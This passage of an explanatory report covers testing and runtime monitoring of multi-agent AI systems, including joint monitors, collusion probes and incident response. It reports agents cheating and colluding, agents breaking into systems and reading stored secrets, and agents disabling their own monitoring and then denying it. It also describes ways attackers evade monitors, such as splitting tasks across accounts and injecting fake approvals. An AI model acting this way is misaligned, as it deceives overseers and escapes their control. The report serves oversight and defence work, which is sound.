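Doing ten times as many runs gives ten times as much information, whereas making each run ten times larger adds almost none. If 30% of the 500 agents in the first row cheated, a tester who treated them as independent would report a margin of error of 4 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 13.

A tester can estimate ρ from how much the share of agents that cheat varies between runs. If the agents acted independently and 30% of them cheated on average, the share in a run of 50 agents would typically differ from 30% by about 6.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). If it instead typically differs by about 21 points, ρ is roughly 0.2.

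Each run provides only one observation of a group outcome, such as whether the agents broke into another system. If none of 10 runs ends in harm, the Wilson interval for the true rate still extends to 28%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 380 runs, all harmless.

Vaid's largest experiment had 9,167 agents by Vaid's count but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. Vaid notes that the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

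### How tests can mislead

A tester can accidentally make a group look safer than it is. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company in which five agents with different jobs handled a customer's outage. The outage lasted long enough that the company should have considered giving the customer credit. Each agent summarised events to suit its own job, and later agents built on those summaries until the record no longer included the cause. In the fifth round, all five received evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record. The company's billing system ended up with the wrong status for the outage. A single agent in the same scenario did not make this mistake.

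Several earlier versions of the test did not produce the problem. In some, the prompts told the agents to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, or listed integrity among their goals. These versions tested whether the agents would follow instructions to be accurate, rather than how they would behave without them. Agents should be tested with such instructions only if they will also have them when deployed.

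In other versions, every role could see the same document. The agents then behaved like people editing one note together, and information no longer got lost between departments. Testers should give each agent only the files it will have in deployment.

The author kept changing the scenario until the failure appeared, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often. To estimate its rate, testers should fix the scenarios and the scoring before the main test, as Vaid did, and choose scenarios that were not used to develop the test.

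Testing with too few agents can also hide a problem. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents running on two older models completed a much smaller share of their proposed code changes with 80 agents than with 10. But adding agents doesn't always make things worse. When Vaid's agents had no examples to follow, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

The number of agents in a test matters most when one unusual agent can change how the others behave. If one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board, a test with 50 agents has a 0.5% chance of including such an agent, while a system with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of including at least one. Testers who can't run a test that large can set up a message board themselves and see whether the agents use it.

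Without a single-agent baseline, a tester can't tell whether a failure comes from the group or from the model, and so doesn't know which to fix. If single agents fail just as often, reorganising the group will probably not help.

### From simulation to full deployment

No simulation can include everything that agents will encounter in real use. Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report for Australia's Gradient Institute, therefore recommend testing in four stages that gradually increase how much harm a failure could do. For the lending system, the stages might look like this:

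| Stage | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Has the agents score invented applicants whose ethnicity and ability to repay it has chosen |
| Sandbox | Runs the agents on past applications in a sealed copy of its systems |
| Pilot | Uses the score for a small share of new applications, with a person checking every refusal |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Uses the score for all applications and regularly compares refusals across ethnic groups |

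In each stage, the bank should test its agents exactly as it plans to deploy them. Reid and colleagues warn that changing a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour depends on small details. They also recommend causing faults deliberately, for example by breaking a tool or interrupting communication, because rare failures may never appear in ordinary runs.

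One proposal is to multiply the failure rate in simulations by a safety factor, to allow for what the simulations leave out. If the agents fail in 2% of simulations and a bank chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for failures in 10% of real cases. Choosing the factor is mostly a matter of judgement, but later stages can help correct it. If the agents fail in 12% of pilot cases, the factor was too low, and the bank should find out why before going further.

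A pilot can also make a group look safer than it is, because people watch it more closely than they will later. If employees correct the agents' misunderstandings as they arise, the bank won't learn whether the agents could have resolved them alone. The bank could reduce this risk by asking employees to record what they would have changed and to step in only when a mistake would affect an applicant.

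## Monitoring joint behaviour while the agents run

Even after careful testing, operators have to monitor a group of agents while it runs. Most monitors are per-instance, meaning that they raise alarms based on a single transcript, message or step. A joint monitor combines evidence from several instances. It costs more to run and intrudes further on privacy, but it can detect harm that no per-instance monitor could find, no matter how capable its underlying model is.

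### What a per-instance monitor can know

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal runs it flags. A high TPR means little on its own, because a monitor that flags every run has a TPR of 100%.

Take the version of the lending example in which a manager wants to keep one ethnic group out, and suppose that a monitor sees only the request that worker A receives. The requests differ slightly between harmful and normal runs:

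| Request to A | Normal runs | Harmful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a purpose | 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| Gives no purpose | 39% | 43% | +4 points |
| Mentions an ethnic group | 1% | 3% | +2 points |

The monitor can only choose which kinds of request to flag. If it flags the last two, its TPR is 46% and its FPR is 40%. This difference of 6 points is the largest it can achieve, and it equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two columns, which is the sum of the positive differences.

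The same reasoning gives a limit for every monitor:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV

Any monitor flags some set of the observations it could make. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is the sum, over that set, of each observation's probability in harmful runs minus its probability in harmless runs. The sum is largest when the monitor flags every observation that is more common in harmful runs and no others, and this maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. Flagging some observations at random can't exceed it, because that only averages the results of flagging different fixed sets. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) proves this limit for monitors that see one fragment of a joint task at a time.

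At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the limit on this monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is 7%. Its best strategy is to flag only the requests that mention an ethnic group, which catches 3% of harmful runs. If the requests were equally common in harmful and normal runs, the total variation distance (TV) would be 0, and the monitor would flag harmful runs no more often than normal ones.

A company with a poor monitor needs to know whether to improve the monitor's rule or give it more information. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) distinguishes these cases using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags and the share of normal runs that it leaves alone. With the monitor's current information, the highest possible value is ½ + ½TV, or 53% here. The monitor that flags only mentions of an ethnic group reaches 51%. A better rule could therefore add at most 2 points,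 and exceeding 53% would require more information.

The extra information has to distinguish harmful runs from normal ones. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out that the limit already covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records. But *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* explains that a limit calculated for fragments does not apply to a monitor that sees the assembled result. In the lending example, such a monitor would examine P's finished score and compare refusals across ethnic groups.

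Experiments in 2026, including those in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues), found that monitors that check one instance at a time often miss harm spread over several agents.

### How much pooling helps

Suppose a monitor gives every instance a suspicion score. In normal groups, the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a harmful group, they average 0.3 with the same standard deviation. One score provides almost no evidence that a group is harmful, because many instances in normal groups score well above 0.3.

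Averaging reduces the noise. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the harmful group's average lies 0.3√n standard deviations above normal. For 1% false alarms, the monitor has to set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above normal. The chance of catching the harmful group is then:

TPR = Φ(0.3√n − 2.33)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

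| Instances pooled | Signal, in standard deviations | Limit on TPR − FPR | TPR with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 12% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 36% | 8% |
| 40 | 1.90 | 66% | 33% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 87% | 75% |

The limit on monitors still applies to pooled scores, but pooling raises it because 100 scores together differ more between harmful and normal groups than one score does.

The calculation assumes that the noise in each score is independent, which is unlikely when the instances share a model. If the scores have a correlation of 0.05, 100 instances provide as much information as about 17 independent ones, by the same formula that applies to agents in a test run. The TPR then falls from 75% to 14%, and adding more instances could not raise it above about 16%. A monitor that ignored the correlation when setting its threshold would raise false alarms for 17% of normal groups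 instead of 1%.

The other assumption is that the monitor has grouped the right instances together. If 40 harmful instances share a pool with 60 harmless ones, the chance of catching them falls from 33% to 13%. Splitting a harmful group also makes it harder to catch. If the monitor divides 100 harmful instances into five pools of 20 and keeps the overall false alarm rate at 1%, it has only about a 28% chance of flagging any of them.

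Often nobody knows in advance which agents are acting together, and 40 agents can form more than a trillion subgroups of two or more. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe two general approaches: judging the whole set by its most suspicious subgroup, or averaging the evidence over all subgroups. They know of no test that is best for every subgroup size and signal strength, and in their experiments no method won on every task.

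Their monitors used probes on each agent's internal activations and combined the results across agents. In one task, agents playing blackjack secretly helped each other count cards by signalling through their public play. On each of four open models, the best method gave a colluding game a higher score than an honest one at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

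Choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates how well the probes work, since a real monitor has to commit to one beforehand. Rose and colleagues also found that probes trained on agents instructed to collude worked only partly on agents that had started colluding by themselves. Still, in one set of 229 such episodes, the agents put their coordination into words in only two, so a monitor that reads only transcripts would have had very little evidence of it.

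### Choosing the group, the evidence and the budget

There are several ways to decide which instances belong together, and each has a blind spot.

| Group by | What it brings together | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything that one customer or employee starts | People who use several accounts |
| Parent task | An orchestrator and all its workers | Agents from separate tasks that find one another |
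| Shared object | Agents that read or changed the same file, page or server | Agents that coordinate without a recorded object |
| Similar content | Related work from unconnected accounts | Parts of one task that look nothing alike |

In the lending example, grouping by parent task would put P, A and B together immediately, while grouping by content might fail because a request for postcodes doesn't resemble a request for shopping records. The opposite would have been true of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where the agents had separate tasks but wrote to the same message board. Grouping them by server would still have hidden them among the many agents that only downloaded packages from it, so a monitor would have needed to group them by the board's own address. A company can use several groupings at once, but four groupings with 1% false alarms each could flag up to 4% of normal activity.

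The monitor can use the same log entries that an investigator needs, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends much the same records. *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests learning how often agents normally exchange messages, and with which other agents, then looking for departures from those patterns. This can be done without reading the messages, but a group that has behaved badly from the start would look normal.

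Messages are the best evidence of a plan, provided the agents use a channel that somebody watches. Changes to shared files can expose a hidden channel. Outcomes are the only evidence that doesn't depend on how the agents worked together. When Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices without any private channel, only the prices could have revealed it. But outcomes may come too late to prevent harm. A bank, for example, has already turned people away by the time it has enough refusals to compare.

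Reading every transcript with a strong model is expensive, and random sampling works badly for joint harm. Suppose 40 of 20,000 instances are cooperating to cause harm, and a reviewer can read 200 transcripts. A random sample has about a one in three chance of including at least one of the 40, but only a 6% chance of including two or more, and a single transcript may look harmless. If the instances are divided into 500 groups of 40, the reviewer could instead read five whole groups at random, but would have only a 1% chance of picking the harmful one. The reviewer is much more likely to find the harm if a cheap check on every instance first identifies a suspicious group to read.

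### A monitor with a memory

The system that Brown and colleagues built works this way. It is for companies whose agents serve many customers, and it is "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier requests from other accounts. Each new request goes through these steps:

1. An ordinary per-instance monitor scores the request from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers.
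3. The system compares those numbers with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. When the highest scores add up to more than a threshold, and enough of them are suspicious individually, the system passes the evidence to a second monitor. It does the same with a single request that looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright.
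5. The second monitor, a language model, reads the evidence together and allows or refuses the new request. Its instructions treat related steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition in one.

In the pooling calculation, adding up only the highest scores keeps innocent requests in the same cluster from diluting the signal, as they would in a simple average. But a large enough cluster will contain some high scores by chance.

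The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic from coding and web agents. Both the ordinary monitor and the stateful one ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Normal conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Normal conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

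The ordinary monitor did fairly well partly because an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a long attack gives a monitor many chances to refuse one. The stateful monitor did better, but both caught fewer attacks in heavier traffic. Brown and colleagues warn that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks when there is a very large amount of normal traffic, and a big provider's traffic could be far heavier than in these tests.

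The stateful monitor also caught more attacks and stopped them sooner. It caught 85.0% of attacks in the heavier traffic, with settings that refused 4.30% of normal conversations. On a measure of the slowest detections, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before it stopped them, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. The ordinary monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% of normal conversations to catch 85.0%. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, because few reached the second monitor.

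Even the lower false alarm rates are high for a commercial service. In traffic with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 normal ones, a monitor with a 1.47% rate would refuse about 400 normal conversations. Most refusals would affect innocent users even if the monitor stopped every attack. The test policy was deliberately strict about security work, so a real service might refuse less. It would probably still do better to send most alarms to a further check than to refuse the requests immediately.

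Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the final version checks a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The researchers had expected it to help mainly against split tasks, but it also caught ordinary attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same method across accounts. A determined attacker can still disguise the parts of a split task well enough to complete some of it.

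### Privacy, teamwork and shared weaknesses

To link accounts, a provider has to compare the conversations of unrelated customers. In the stateful monitor, one model may read excerpts from several customers side by side. A bank might reasonably object to having its agents' work stored next to a competitor's, even if only software reads it. The provider can keep only suspicious excerpts, delete them after a fixed period, and let employees see them only after the second monitor raises an alarm. But if it deletes excerpts too early, the monitor may miss a slow attack. Grouping by parent task inside one company raises fewer problems, since the company already holds all the transcripts.

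Joint monitors also raise false alarms about ordinary teamwork. Honest agents divide up work, talk in private and reach the same conclusions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore tests monitors on honest groups that resemble colluders:

- agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel
- agents that receive instructions to collude and refuse
- agents that openly state a preference
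- groups that costs openly push towards one choice

A company should include its own busiest honest teams in the same way. It should also decide whether the monitor must catch every attempt at collusion or only those that succeed, and whether it must do so before the agents act. A monitor that detects a rigged vote only after the count can help an investigator but can't prevent the result.

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 groups of agents a day and one group is harmful. With a 1% false alarm rate, staff would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about ten a day, but in the pooling example, the chance of catching a harmful group of 100 instances would fall from 75% to 46%.

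A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful groups of agents and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, but if the second misses 60% of the groups that the first misses, both will miss 12%. A model from another developer is a sensible choice for the second monitor, though different models often make the same mistakes.

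The text under review can also influence the monitor. Some of the people attacking the stateful monitor filled their conversations with fake approvals and fake results from other safety checks. The monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) but missed them in the other 116, even though its instructions told it to treat everything it read as untrusted.

Agents may also interfere with the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. The monitor should run under an account that the agents can't use, and if it suddenly stops reporting, staff should treat that as an alarm.

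### OpenAI's plan after the July attack

Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, on internal coding work. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI is extending this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which analyse the model's reasoning and tool use.

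OpenAI wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, on-call staff let the run continue after an alert. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

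By October the system had several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and then a human response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats monitoring as one safeguard alongside alignment, isolated test environments and measures that block dangerous requests.

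Only part of OpenAI's August plan concerns joint behaviour. OpenAI intends to escalate cases of unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, which would include a message board like the one in July. But the technical report gives no method for combining weak evidence from several agents. Many of the July agents wrote openly about cheating, so a monitor that read each agent separately could have caught them. OpenAI's claim that its new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in is therefore plausible. But it is weak evidence that the system would catch a harmful task split into innocent instructions, because the agents carrying them out may reason innocently too.

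The plan also depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, points to a news report that OpenAI was trying a technique that makes models reveal less of it. If models do reveal less, monitoring will have to rely more on activation probes and records of what the agents did.

### Who can stop a whole group

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it quickly. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets (such as access keys), took control of a machine that hosted Artifactory, and created an administrator account. Under the rule OpenAI adopted afterwards, paging responders at 12:03 would have led to a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

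The responders may not have known what to pause. The alert concerned unusual activity by Artifactory accounts, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt runs across the company by workload, type of agent or type of evaluation. These would let responders stop a whole class of runs before they know which instances are causing the problem.

Stopping individual agents is not enough if others can continue their work. The person in charge needs to be able to do four things:

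- pause every instance in the group, including workers that other agents have started
- prevent new instances from starting
- cancel the credentials the agents use, including any they have shared or stolen
- make the shared environment read-only and save a copy for investigators

The last two matter because a group's work can remain after its members have stopped, as when later agents found the keys that earlier ones had left on Artifactory. A company should rehearse the whole procedure. It should also decide what happens to half-finished work, since stopping a group of payment agents between a charge and a delivery could also cause harm.

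A named person on every shift should have the authority to pause the group of agents without first getting agreement from the team that runs it, since that team may have a deadline. That person shouldn't be penalized for pausing an expensive run over a false alarm. OpenAI's plan includes deciding who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It makes sense to set a lower bar for pausing than for restarting, because a mistaken pause usually only delays the work.

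Authority over a group also depends on who owns the agents, because, as Reid and colleagues note, an organisation can reach every agent only in a system it governs alone. In a marketplace, each member can stop only its own agents, so the rules should let the operator suspend all trading between them. On the open internet, nobody can stop the whole group. A company can withdraw its own agents and block the others from its systems, and the services that host the agents or their message boards may be able to shut down some of the others.
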